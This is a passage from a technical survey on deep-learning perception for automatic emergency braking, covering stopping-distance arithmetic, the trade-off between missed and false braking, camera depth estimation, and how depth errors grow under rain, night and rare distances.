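# Deep-Learning Perception for Automatic Emergency Braking and Its Safety Assurance under Distribution Shift

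## How automatic emergency braking works and how it can fail

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a driver-assistance function that applies a car's brakes, without any action by the driver, when a collision is imminent. Research programmes on it began in the 1990s, and about 90 percent of new light vehicles built for the US market in 2022 had it, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the US road-safety agency, NHTSA. AEB mainly targets rear-end crashes, though many systems also brake for pedestrians. US police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in 2019, and 1,798 people died in them.

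The agency uses the term AEB to cover a warning to the driver, automatic braking if the driver does not respond, and extra brake force if the driver presses the pedal too gently. Automatic braking requires the most from the sensors because the car then stops based only on its own measurements.

### From the sensor to the brakes

An AEB system has to determine whether something is in the car's path, how far away it is and how fast the gap is shrinking. Radar measures distance fairly directly from an echo's travel time, and closing speed from the shift in the echo's frequency, but it is poor at distinguishing kinds of object. Lidar scans the scene with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points, each with a measured distance. A camera is much better for identifying objects, but it records only colour and brightness, so software has to infer the distance. Some of the cars NHTSA tested while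 preparing its rule used only a camera, and others combined a camera with radar.

Detection software marks the objects in each image or scan, usually by drawing a box around each one, and links the boxes from one frame to the next. A further step discards whatever lies outside the corridor that the car is about to drive through. For the objects that remain, the system computes the time to collision. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which sets technical requirements for these systems, defines it as the distance to the target along the direction of travel, divided by the relative speed in that direction:

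TTC = d / v

A car moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 40 m away has a time to collision of 2 s. The formula is limited because it assumes constant speeds. For example, two cars travelling 10 m apart at the same speed have an infinite time to collision until the one in front brakes. To address this, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) supplements simple motion formulas with a calculation of all the positions each vehicle could reach.

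A camera can also give the time to collision without a distance measurement. An object's height in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so if the box around it grows from h₁ to h₂ while the distance falls from d₁ to d₂, then h₂/h₁ = d₁/d₂. Subtracting 1 from both sides gives h₂/h₁ − 1 = (d₁ − d₂)/d₂. The numerator on the right is the closing speed v times the interval Δt between frames, so the time to collision, d₂/v, equals Δt/(h₂/h₁ − 1). One pipeline in *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) uses this formula. The others replace it with a small neural network that takes in crops of the object from the last three frames. One likely reason is that the formula is sensitive to small errors in the box height. With frames 0.1 s apart, a box that grows from 50 to 51 pixels implies a collision in 5 s, but if a one-pixel error makes the second height 52, the formula gives 2.5 s.

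In published designs, the decision to warn or brake is mostly a short set of hand-written conditions. The system in *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) brakes when the radar places an object between 3 and 25 m away, the time to collision is under 3.5 s, and a check on the matching patch of the camera image confirms that something is there. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) describes a system that first warns the driver, then applies 90 percent, 95 percent and finally full braking as the time to collision drops below successive thresholds.

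Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, used a controller that brakes based on the time to collision and a "warning index". The warning index is the spare distance beyond what the car needs to brake, divided by the distance it covers in a driver's reaction time of 2 s. The car brakes lightly if only one value falls below its threshold, and as hard as it can if both do.

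Neural networks handle the early steps. They detect and classify objects and, in camera systems, often estimate distance or closing rate. Conventional code then applies the thresholds and issues the brake command. Engineers can read that code line by line, but a correct rule still produces the wrong action when its input is wrong. In the design that Cleaveland and colleagues used, the car does not brake unless the network reports an obstacle, however close the obstacle is.

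### The distance a stop needs

Suppose a car travels at speed v and brakes with a constant deceleration a. It stops after v/a seconds. Its speed falls evenly from v to zero, so its average speed during the stop is v/2, and it covers (v/2) × (v/a) = v²/(2a). Before the brakes bite there is a delay t, while the computer processes images and pressure builds in the brake lines, and the car covers another vt in that time. The whole stopping distance is

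D = vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s with 8 m/s² of braking, a hard stop on a dry road, the braking itself takes 400/16 = 25 m. A delay of 0.2 s adds 4 m. The same arithmetic at other speeds gives:

| Speed | Distance during a 0.2 s delay | Braking distance at 8 m/s² | Total | Time to collision at the last useful moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 2 m | 6.25 m | 8.25 m | 0.83 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 4 m | 25 m | 29 m | 1.45 s |
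| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 6 m | 56.25 m | 62.25 m | 2.08 s |

If the vehicle ahead is moving at a constant speed, the closing speed replaces v, and D is the gap the car needs.

The last column is D divided by v, or t + v/(2a). It rises with speed, so no single threshold for the time to collision suits every road. A threshold of 1.45 s is right at 20 m/s. At 30 m/s it triggers braking too late, and at 10 m/s it triggers braking 14.5 m from the obstacle, when 8.25 m would be enough. Designers therefore make the thresholds depend on speed. A system that brakes only for objects within 25 m cannot stop in time from 20 m/s at 8 m/s² if there is any delay. At 5 m/s², the minimum deceleration that the United Nations regulation requires an emergency system to demand, the braking distance from 20 m/s rises to 40 m.

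### Missed braking and false braking

Missed braking is a failure to brake, or braking too late, when a collision is imminent. Even a brief loss of detection can cause it. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports simulated motorway driving in which the car ahead disappeared from the perception output for a little over 0.4 s. The controller treated the returning car as a new object, and braking began on average 0.6 s later than normal. Collisions followed in 27.3 percent of the runs. At 20 m/s, a car covers 12 m in 0.6 s, about half of the braking distance in the example above. Overestimating the distance to the obstacle has much the same effect as a delay.

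False braking, also called phantom or ghost braking by drivers, is automatic braking when no collision is imminent. NHTSA tests for it with a steel plate lying flat on the road, the kind used to cover roadwork trenches, and with a gap between two parked cars. Honda told the agency that where a road bends left, a car parked on the right can be straight ahead of the sensors even though the driver is about to steer past it.

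Automatic emergency braking has to trade off missed braking against false braking because the evidence improves as the car gets closer to an object. If the system brakes early, while the object is still small, distant and uncertain, it will sometimes brake for something harmless. Waiting for several frames to agree reduces these mistakes but leaves less distance in which to stop.

Two recent designs illustrate the trade-off between missed collisions and false braking. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an entry in a simulated driving competition whose brake was first set to trigger easily. When replayed on recorded runs, it braked at least 1 s before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions, but it also braked in 29 of 46 runs where nothing was wrong. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) presents a brake that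 acts only after several consecutive alarming scans. In trials with crossing traffic, it braked falsely in only 1.12 percent of the harmless cases but missed 24.2 percent of the collisions that braking could have prevented. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the tests used different scenes and counted differently. A false-braking rate of 1.12 percent, or about one in ninety harmless crossings, could still be significant in a city, where a car meets many crossings, though most are presumably less close than the ones in the trials.

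The better setting depends on what other systems the car has and on who judges the results. The brake that missed a quarter of the avoidable crossing collisions is a backup to another driving system, which should handle most conflicts first. The competition's scoring rules do not void a run when another vehicle hits the car from behind, so they favour cautious braking more than real road conditions would.

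Carmakers raised the same trade-off with NHTSA. They argued that requiring systems to avoid all contact at high test speeds would make them brake earlier and cause more false braking, sometimes when the driver could still steer around the obstacle. The agency replied that it did not expect false activations from well-designed systems. For instance, a system that can detect the shape of the road would not brake for the parked car in Honda's example. Both arguments can be right, because lowering a given detector's threshold reduces missed collisions but increases false braking, and only a better detector reduces both. The agency's answer therefore depends on how good perception can become.

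The two failures also differ in what the driver can do about them. If the system fails to brake, an attentive driver can still brake or steer, and the warning is meant to prompt this. The United Nations regulation requires the warning for a car ahead to come at least 0.8 s before automatic braking, if the system can foresee the collision that early. An amendment proposed in 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026), keeps that figure. However, 0.8 s is shorter than the 2 s reaction time that Cleaveland and colleagues assume for an average driver, and the function exists mainly for drivers who are not paying attention. Drivers may sometimes compensate for missed braking, but it would be unwise to rely on them to do so.

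The driver has even less chance of correcting false braking. The regulation requires a way to override the system, for example by pressing the accelerator to the floor. But braking at 8 m/s² takes 16 m/s off the car's speed in 2 s, so a driver who was travelling at 20 m/s and takes 2 s to react will have slowed to 4 m/s before the override begins. The main danger then comes from the vehicle behind, whose driver had no reason to expect sudden braking. The regulation also acknowledges that false braking can annoy drivers into switching the system off, which leaves them without automatic braking when a collision is imminent.

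### Test accuracy and safe stopping

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train it on examples with known answers, called training data, by adjusting the values to reduce the difference between the network's outputs and those answers. They then measure its error on test data, which are examples kept out of training. For a network that only reports whether an obstacle is present, the error rate is the total number of false alarms and misses divided by the number of test images.

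That number measures how well the network performs on images like those in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which the training data was collected and those the car meets in use, such as snow when the data was collected in summer. An adversarial input is an image, or a physical object in view of the camera, designed to make the network err. Manufacturers can limit their promises by stating an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which the system is meant to work. The United Nations regulation similarly limits its performance figures for braking behind another car to dry roads with at least 1,000 lux of light, and states that systems may not reach them in other conditions.

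Even in familiar conditions, a network's average accuracy can be misleading. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) trained a network on 800 images to recognise cows on the road in a driving simulator. It reached 95 percent accuracy on 200 images kept back for testing. They then varied the cow's position, the direction it faced and the amount of red in the picture. Some of the mistakes were clustered in a region of similar scenes where the network did not report the cow. When they ran the simulator with the misclassified images, the car hit the cow in most of the runs.

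An error rate of 5 percent is dangerous because the errors cluster. Successive frames show the same animal in the same light, so a network that misses it once will probably miss it again. If the errors were independent, four misses in a row would happen about six times in a million, and a single missed frame would delay the car's response by only a fraction of a second.

Other errors do no harm. In a second system tested by Dreossi and colleagues, radar took over at distances under 30 m, so the network's error on an image of a car less than 5 m away did not affect the braking. An average over test images gives harmful and harmless errors the same weight. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* proposes weighing errors by their consequences instead, measuring a false detection by the speed the car needlessly loses and a missed detection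 by the hardest braking the car then needs.

Tests on fixed images also leave out the closed loop of driving, in which each braking action changes the next image. If the system detects an obstacle late, the car is closer and moving faster at the next frame than it would have been with earlier braking, so it has less room to stop. Cleaveland and colleagues ran 500 simulated approaches to a stationary car, starting 50 m away at 20 m/s, with a modern detection network and the controller described above. Stopping within that distance requires a deceleration of only 4 m/s² if braking starts at once, but the car crashed in 330 of the runs. A system can therefore have a low average error on test images and still fail to stop the car in time. On roads unlike those in the images, the average error does not show how often this will happen.

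## How a convolutional network estimates distance from a camera image

A camera records the direction from which light arrives, but not how far the light has travelled. A point X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead appears in the image at (fX/Z, fY/Z), where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves both fractions unchanged, so a car 50 m away and a replica twice as large 100 m away give the same picture. An object close to a camera with a short focal length can also look the same as one far from a camera with a long focal length, as Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *What the Averages Hide*, a comparison of recent depth-estimation models.

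A network has to learn from examples which distances usually go with which images, because it cannot calculate distance from the pixels alone. Its estimates fail when the usual relation does not hold.

### The cues in a single image

Two regularities are especially useful on roads. One is that most cars are of similar size. If a car of width W is w pixels wide in the image, the projection formula gives w = fW/Z, and therefore

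Z = fW/w

The other is that most obstacles stand on the road. If the camera is H metres above a flat road, the point where an obstacle touches the road appears y pixels below the horizon, and the same reasoning gives

Z = fH/y

The first formula requires the object's real width. The second requires a flat road and a known camera angle, because the angle determines where the horizon falls in the image. A network can learn to approximate both formulas during training, so engineers don't have to program them in.

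In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested which cue one network had learned by cutting cars out of road photographs and pasting them back in at other sizes and positions. They expected other cues, such as converging lines, fine texture and haze, to matter little in low-resolution road images. When they moved a car up the image without shrinking it, the network still estimated a greater distance, though the estimate was somewhat too high. When they shrank the car but kept its lowest point in place, the estimated distance did not change. The network was using position on the road plane and ignoring apparent size.

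The camera's angle affects the network's distance estimates. When a car brakes, it pitches forward and the whole image shifts. Van Dijk and de Croon found that the network's estimate of the horizon moved by only 60 to 71 percent of the true shift, which changed the estimated distances to obstacles.

Their test covered one network trained on one dataset, but much newer models also rely on an object's vertical position in the image. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) showed images to eleven models and asked which of two objects was closer. In computer-generated scenes where the lower object was farther away, one model answered correctly only 7.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Vertical position misled eight of the eleven models more than size did. Models could reasonably learn to rely on vertical position from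 ordinary photographs, because in the real images they examined, the lower object was closer in 76 percent of pairs with a clear difference in height, whereas the larger object was closer in only 58 percent of pairs with a clear difference in size.

In another model they tested, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal values picked the closer object in 99.0 percent of the scenes with misleading positions, but the model's own answers were right in 42.8 percent. The network had computed the depth order but mostly relied on the position cue to answer. These models do not control brakes, but the result suggests that accurate internal information does not guarantee a correct output.

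### Convolution, training and average error

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of adjustable numbers called weights. A 5 × 5 filter multiplies the pixel values in a 5 × 5 patch by its weights and adds the results into a single number. It then moves to the next patch and repeats this with the same weights. For example, a filter with negative weights in its upper rows and positive weights in its lower rows gives a large number where something dark lies directly above something light, such as at the lower edge of a car's shadow on a sunlit road.

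Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The network usually replaces negative values in these maps with zero, an operation called ReLU, and passes the maps to the next layer, whose filters combine the patterns into larger ones. If a filter moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), its map has half the width and height of its input. Because a filter uses the same weights everywhere, it responds the same way to a wheel anywhere in the image. The network needs additional components to use position as a cue, so many designs end with fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every place in the map.

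The measure of error that training reduces is the loss. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, give the two standard choices. With n examples, estimated distances Ẑᵢ and true distances Zᵢ, they are

L₁ = (1/n) Σ |Ẑᵢ − Zᵢ|

L₂ = (1/n) Σ (Ẑᵢ − Zᵢ)²

The choice of loss function affects which errors training removes first. For a car 100 m away, a 5 percent error is 5 m, while for a car 20 m away it is 1 m. The L₁ loss weights the distant error five times as heavily as the near one, and the L₂ loss weights it 25 times as heavily. A designer may want to reverse this weighting, since the nearer car is usually more urgent.

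Mean absolute error is the same quantity as L₁ and is usually reported for test images. A network that overestimates the distance by 3 m on one image and underestimates it by 3 m on the next has a mean absolute error of 3 m, although its signed errors average to zero.

### Three ways to get a distance

The most direct approach is to train a network to output the distance itself. *Learning Object-Specific Distance From a Monocular Image* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that takes an image and a box around each object. Convolutional layers process the whole image once to produce feature maps. A pooling step then extracts the part of the maps inside each box and resizes it to a fixed size, and three fully connected layers convert the result into a distance in metres. The training data were 3,712 images with 23,841 objects from KITTI, a widely used collection of driving recordings,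 with lidar supplying the true distances.

The network also learned to classify each object during training. In the basic design, this cut the average relative error from 66 to 31 percent, probably because an object's category indicates its real size, which the formula Z = fW/w needs. The full network placed 85 percent of cars within a factor of 1.25 of their true distance, compared with 35 percent for a simpler method that used only the height and width of the box.

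The second design uses a network, or older image-processing software, to find the object and then calculates the distance by geometry. Engineers can inspect the calculation, and its errors are easy to derive. Suppose the software measures a car as one pixel too narrow. The estimate becomes fW/(w − 1), which is too large by

fW/(w − 1) − fW/w = fW/(w(w − 1)) = Z/(w − 1)

For a car many pixels wide, this is close to Z/w, and substituting w = fW/Z gives Z²/(fW). The error therefore grows with the square of the distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a car 1.8 m wide:

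| True distance | Width in the image | Estimate if one pixel too narrow | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 72 pixels | 25.4 m | 0.4 m |
| 50 m | 36 pixels | 51.4 m | 1.4 m |
| 100 m | 18 pixels | 105.9 m | 5.9 m |

At 100 m, measuring the car one pixel too wide makes the distance estimate 5.3 m too short, while measuring it one pixel too narrow makes the estimate 5.9 m too long. If both errors are equally likely, the estimates are therefore a little too long on average. An error in the assumed width changes the estimate by the same percentage at every distance. If the car is 1.6 m wide rather than the assumed 1.8 m, the estimate is 12.5 percent too long.

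One way to avoid the uncertainty about width is to use number plates. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Reddy, 2026) uses the height of the printed characters, which regulations fix within narrow limits. But a plate 0.3 m wide spans only 6 pixels at 50 m with the same camera, so measuring it one pixel too narrow would add 10 m to the estimate.

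The road-plane formula does not need the object's size, but it is very sensitive to the camera's angle. *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026) states that 2° of pitch causes an error of more than 10 percent at typical following distances. The error can be much larger. With the camera above mounted 1.2 m over the road, a car 50 m away touches the road 24 pixels below the horizon, and 2° of pitch shifts the image by 35 pixels. Even 0.1° shifts it by 1.7 pixels, which changes the estimate by about 4 m. Zhu and colleagues tested a standard road-plane method and found that it placed 70 percent of cars within a factor of 1.25 of their true distance. A few of its errors were enormous, probably because the formula divides by a number close to zero when the contact point is near the horizon.

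Some systems measure the horizon instead of assuming its position. *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (Ali, 2020) finds it from the lane markings. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance cameras, holds a patent that combines the two formulas, *Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2012). The system uses the road plane to get a rough distance in each frame, and from that it calculates the real width of the car ahead. It averages the width over many frames because the width is constant, whereas averaging the changing distance would blur real motion. The averaging is done by a Kalman filter, which weights each new measurement according to its expected error. The system then puts the smoothed width into Z = fW/w to get the distance. Random errors in the width shrink as frames accumulate, but a camera angle that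 is consistently wrong in one direction still biases it.

The third design estimates a distance for every pixel, producing a dense depth map. In *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network*, Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus (2014) used one convolutional network to make a coarse map of the whole scene and another to refine the details. They noted that much of the uncertainty was in the overall scale, so a map could have the right shape but place everything too near or too far.

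Getting the scale right remains the main difficulty. Jiang and colleagues tested 11 recent models on 4,406 images and counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of its pixels had an estimated distance within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The best model failed on 7.7 percent of images. Across all the models, 79 percent of failures had the right shape and only the wrong scale. Knowing the camera's focal length helped considerably. MoGe-2, for example, failed on 20.5 percent of images without it and 8.1 percent with it. Carmakers know the focal length of their own cameras, so the lower figure is more relevant to cars.

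Road scenes varied in difficulty. When given the focal length, the best model failed on only 0.3 percent of the KITTI images. But on DDAD, another set of driving images, about half of all failures also had the wrong shape. In the hardest of these scenes, open ground stretching from near to far filled just a few rows of pixels, and all 11 models misjudged how distance increased across those rows. Model rankings also vary by dataset. *Depth Anything 3* (2025) did best among the models it was compared with on one set of mixed indoor and outdoor scenes, but not on KITTI.

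A braking system then has to reduce the depth map to one distance per obstacle, which *R4D* (2022) notes is difficult because boxes fit loosely and objects hide one another. A box around a car usually includes some of the road and background behind it, so averaging its pixels would overestimate the car's distance. To handle the same problem in their lidar data, Zhu and colleagues sorted each object's points from nearest to farthest and used the distance of the point a tenth of the way through the list, which ignores both the background and a few stray near points.

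### A small network that drives the brakes

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a complete braking system of the direct kind that runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead from each camera image, and a second component uses that distance and the car's speed to decide how hard to brake.

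| Layers of the distance network | Size | Stride |
|---|---|---|
| 3 convolutional, ReLU | 24, 36 and 48 filters of 5 × 5 | 2 |
| 2 convolutional, ReLU | 64 and 64 filters of 3 × 3 | 1 |
| 3 fully connected, ReLU | 100, 50 and 10 units | – |
| Output, sigmoid | 1 unit | – |

The sigmoid function limits the output to between 0 and 1, so the software has to rescale it to get a distance in metres. For colour images, the five convolutional layers contain about 131,000 weights. Each value that the last of these layers outputs depends on a patch of 61 × 61 pixels, and the fully connected layers combine these values across the whole image.

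The network was trained on 8,160 images from simulated runs in which the car started at 90 to 100 km/h, about 100 m from a stopped car, with little or no rain. After 100 passes through the data, the mean absolute error was 0.54 m on the training images and 0.56 m on test images. The small difference indicates that the network had not simply memorised its training images. But both sets came from the same simulated conditions, and in heavier rain the error reached almost 11 m.

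The brake controller is also learned. Cai and Koutsoukos trained it on 1,000 simulated approaches using reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to increase a reward. The reward favoured stopping between 1 and 3 m from the car ahead. In the run they present, the car started 97.56 m away at 26.90 m/s (96.84 km/h) and stopped after 7.00 s, 1.98 m from the other car.

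The run required high accuracy but only gentle braking. The car stopped from that speed in 95.58 m, an average deceleration of only 3.8 m/s². At 8 m/s², it could have stopped in 45 m. The controller was aiming for a comfortable stop and had time to correct early errors by braking harder later. An emergency system that waits until the last useful moment to brake can't correct errors this way.

### From an error in metres to an impact speed

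In the earlier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop after the brakes engage. If the system waits until the estimated distance is 25 m, but the estimate is 5 m too long, braking starts 20 m from the obstacle. Braking at a constant rate a over a distance d reduces the square of the car's speed by 2ad, so the square of the impact speed is 400 − 2 × 8 × 20 = 80, and the car hits the obstacle at about 8.9 m/s (32 km/h).

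The general result is simpler. If braking starts e metres too late, the impact speed is

u = √(2ae)

For a given shortfall, the impact speed does not depend on the original speed, so a car that was doing 108 km/h hits no faster than one that was doing 72 km/h. Impact speed grows with the square root of the shortfall, so the first metre adds the most. With braking at 8 m/s², a shortfall of 1 m leads to an impact at 4 m/s, and a shortfall of 4 m to one at 8 m/s. Even 0.56 m, the average error of Cai and Koutsoukos's network, leads to an impact at 3 m/s. At 30 m/s, where the braking distance is 56 m, measuring the width of the car ahead one pixel too small in every frame makes the distance estimate 1.8 m too long and leads to an impact at 5.4 m/s.

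If the estimate is 5 m too short instead, the car starts braking at 30 m and stops 5 m early. Larger underestimates cause false braking, but the car does not hit the obstacle. Mean absolute error counts overestimates and underestimates equally and, like any average over test images, gives harmless errors the same weight as harmful ones. The size and frequency of overestimates near the point where braking has to begin matter most.

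The average signed error does not show this either, because large errors in opposite directions cancel. Jiang and colleagues found that MoGe-2 had almost no average bias in scale on one set of images but still failed on 19.1 percent of them. A useful test would report the distribution of signed errors at distances near the braking threshold. It would also have to record how long the errors last, because an overestimate caused by an unusually narrow car persists throughout the approach.

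Designers can allow for overestimates by braking early. Cai and Koutsoukos used the network's average errors to choose their minimum gap of 1 m, but some errors can be several metres even when the average is 0.56 m. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) instead used the largest error in its dataset for a similar small network. This is safer, but a single image with a large error can make the car brake early everywhere.

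If a camera system overestimates every distance by 10 percent, the closing speed calculated from those distances is also 10 percent too high, so the time to collision, which is distance divided by closing speed, is still correct. Dagan, Mano and colleagues, in *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, avoid the problem of scale by computing the time directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image. The distance error matters when the speed comes from another source, as in Cai and Koutsoukos's controller, or when the system compares the distance with the car's stopping distance.

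### Cameras, radar and newer networks in production cars

Carmakers have a financial reason to estimate distance with cameras instead of lidar. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) puts the cost of a single camera at $20 to $50 in volume production and that of an automotive lidar at $500 to $5,000. Lidar, however, is accurate to centimetres beyond 100 m.

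Reddy writes that production systems get the distance to the car ahead from radar, laser scanners or stereo cameras. A stereo system uses two cameras a known distance apart and calculates distance from how far an object shifts between the two images, which removes the ambiguity of scale. Reddy's claim is probably too broad, since Mobileye's patent shows that a supplier had worked out a single-camera method years earlier, although the patent does not establish which cars use it. A 2017 book hosted by Austria-Forum describes a common arrangement in which the camera's main role is to identify what kind of object the radar has detected.

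Combining sensors in this way is called sensor fusion. A standard method weights each distance by the inverse of its expected squared error. If a radar measures 50 m with a typical error of 0.5 m, and a camera estimates 56 m with a typical error of 3 m, the weights are 4 and 0.11, and the combined estimate is 50.2 m. The method works only if both sensors are measuring the same object and the expected errors are realistic. If the software matches the radar echo from a roadside sign to the car in the image, the result can be worse than either measurement.

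The radar-guided design described earlier uses a different form of fusion, in which the radar supplies the distance and the camera only confirms that something is there. An error in the camera's distance estimate would do no harm in such a system, but the car does not brake if the camera fails to confirm a real obstacle.

The networks have changed a great deal since 2020. Ten of the 11 models that Jiang and colleagues tested use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to all the others from the first layer. The other builds on a vision-language model with about 4 billion weights. Liu and colleagues report that an early transformer design reduced relative error by up to 28 percent compared with convolutional networks, which struggled to capture the layout of a whole scene. These are research models, and their popularity in papers is weak evidence of what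 runs on the much smaller computers in ordinary cars.

Cai and Koutsoukos's network is therefore a fair model of one step in a camera-based system, in which software estimates distance from an image and a controller acts on the estimate. It leaves out protections that a production car may have, including a second sensor, tracking of objects over many frames and a separate detector that draws a box around each obstacle. If radar supplied the distance, an 11 m camera error like the one in the rain might not affect braking. In a car that relies on a single camera, tracking would smooth out random errors but would not remove an overestimate that persists across frames.

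## Why distance estimates go wrong in unfamiliar conditions

A network's average error on test images applies only to conditions like those in the test. To make this precise, let ℓ(x) be the network's error in metres on an image x. Let P(x) be the probability of that image in the conditions that produced the training and test data, and Q(x) its probability in the conditions the car meets. The expected errors, summed over all possible images, are

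R_P = Σ P(x) ℓ(x)

R_Q = Σ Q(x) ℓ(x)

Distribution shift means that Q differs from P. Testing measures R_P, but the car's safety depends on R_Q.

Suppose one image in 1,000 under P shows heavy rain, and the network is wrong by 11 m on those images and by 0.5 m on all others. Then the average error R_P is 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 11 = 0.51 m. On a wet afternoon when half the images show heavy rain, the average error R_Q is 5.75 m, although the network has not changed.

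The error in training conditions, R_P, usefully limits the error in use, R_Q, only if no image is much more likely in use than in training. If Q(x) is at most C times P(x) for every image x, then R_Q is at most C × R_P. Here heavy rain is 500 times as common in use as in training, so the limit is about 255 m, which is too large to be useful. If the training conditions included no heavy rain, no finite C would meet this condition, and R_P would put no limit on R_Q.

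Q can differ from P because the light or weather changes, because a familiar situation becomes more common, or because something new is on the road. A different camera can also violate the formulas' assumption that each image has one correct distance, because the same image can correspond to a different distance with a new lens or mounting.

### The rain experiment

Cai and Koutsoukos tested their simulated braking system under a change in appearance. The CARLA simulator has a precipitation setting that runs from 0 to 100, and for the training images they drew it at random between 0 and 20. In the test runs, the rain intensified as the car approached the stopped car. The setting started between 0 and 10, began to climb after 0.5 to 1.5 s at 2 to 10 points per second, and levelled off after about 5 s. It was capped at 60. It stayed below 20 in 108 of the 200 runs and went above 20 in the other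 92.

In the illustrated run, the setting passed 20 after 2.0 s. The network's error then grew to almost 11 m, and the controller did not stop the car before it hit the lead car. The network presumably overestimated the distance, since the controller braked too little. A car that began emergency braking 11 m too late, decelerating at 8 m/s², would hit the obstacle at √(2 × 8 × 11) ≈ 13 m/s, or 48 km/h.

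The simulated rain changed only the images. The tyres gripped as well as on a dry road, so the collision came from errors in the distance estimates. Real rain would also increase the stopping distance. If a wet road cut the deceleration from 8 to 5 m/s², a car travelling at 26.9 m/s would need 72 m to stop instead of 45 m.

One run shows that this failure can happen, but not how often. Cai and Koutsoukos used the 200 runs to test a detector of unfamiliar inputs and stopped the simulation whenever it raised an alarm, so they did not count collisions. The value of 20 only marks the upper end of the training range, and their results do not show whether the estimates became dangerous at 25 or only at 50.

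### Night and bad weather on real roads

Cai and Koutsoukos's network was small. Much larger networks trained on far more images handle bad weather better, but they still lose accuracy. The usual measure is the mean relative error over the m pixels with a known distance:

(1/m) Σ |Ẑᵢ − Zᵢ| / Zᵢ

Zhang, Li and Yang (2026) compared many models on this measure in *OpenDepth*. The table gives their results for their own model and for the small version of Depth Anything V2, a widely used pretrained model.

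| Test images | Depth Anything V2 | OpenDepth |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, fair weather | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| KITTI, artificially darkened | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| KITTI, artificial snow | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| DrivingStereo, fog | 10.3% | 8.5% |
| DrivingStereo, rain | 12.5% | 9.7% |
| DrivingStereo, cloud | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| nuScenes, night | 20.0% | 14.5% |
| RobotCar, night | 23.9% | 17.0% |

KITTI and its darkened copies offer the cleanest comparison because the camera and the streets are the same. The real night images come from other cities and other cameras, so darkness is only part of the reason for their higher errors. Both models did worse on the cloudy images than on rain or fog, although an overcast sky hardly makes a road difficult to see, which shows how much factors other than visibility matter.

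All these figures leave out errors in overall scale, because Zhang and colleagues rescaled each estimated depth map to fit the true distances before scoring it. This is common practice for models that estimate only relative depth. A map that places everything 30 percent too far away can therefore get a perfect score, but a car that used it would brake late. When Jiang and colleagues scored estimates in metres, most of the failures were of this kind.

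Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ROVR-Open-Dataset*, collected about 200,000 driving images from three continents and measured errors in metres on roughly 10,000 test images. About 11 percent of the training images showed night and 4 percent showed rain. One network trained on them, VA-DepthNet, had a mean relative error of 18 percent in normal conditions and 17 percent both at night and in rain. Only one of the three networks they trained, IEBins, had a large fall in accuracy, although Guo and colleagues write that accuracy falls noticeably at night and most in rain. In rain, the share of pixels that IEBins placed within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance dropped from 85 to 70 percent.

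Darkness and rain may thus do much less harm when the training data includes them. The rain result is less certain because wet asphalt returns fewer lidar points. The score excludes every pixel without a lidar point, so it may have left out some of the hardest parts of the scene.

There is also some evidence that the newest models handle weather without special training. *MetricAnything* (2026) presents pictures from a test vehicle in real rain and fog and describes the depth maps as accurate. But the model also received measurements from a range sensor, so the result is only weak evidence about a car with only a camera.

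### Rare distances and strange objects

A network can also fail on ordinary scenes if they were rare in its training data. Most lidar measurements come from nearby surfaces, so a depth network gets little practice with distant ones. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, tested three recent models on German city streets, using lidar that reaches beyond 400 m. Their mean relative errors were:

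| Model | 0–100 m | 100–200 m | Over 200 m | All distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapAnything | 15.3% | 51.6% | 77.8% | 16.0% |
| Depth Anything 3 | 27.3% | 48.1% | 70.8% | 27.7% |
| UniDAC | 39.3% | 32.7% | 56.7% | 39.2% |

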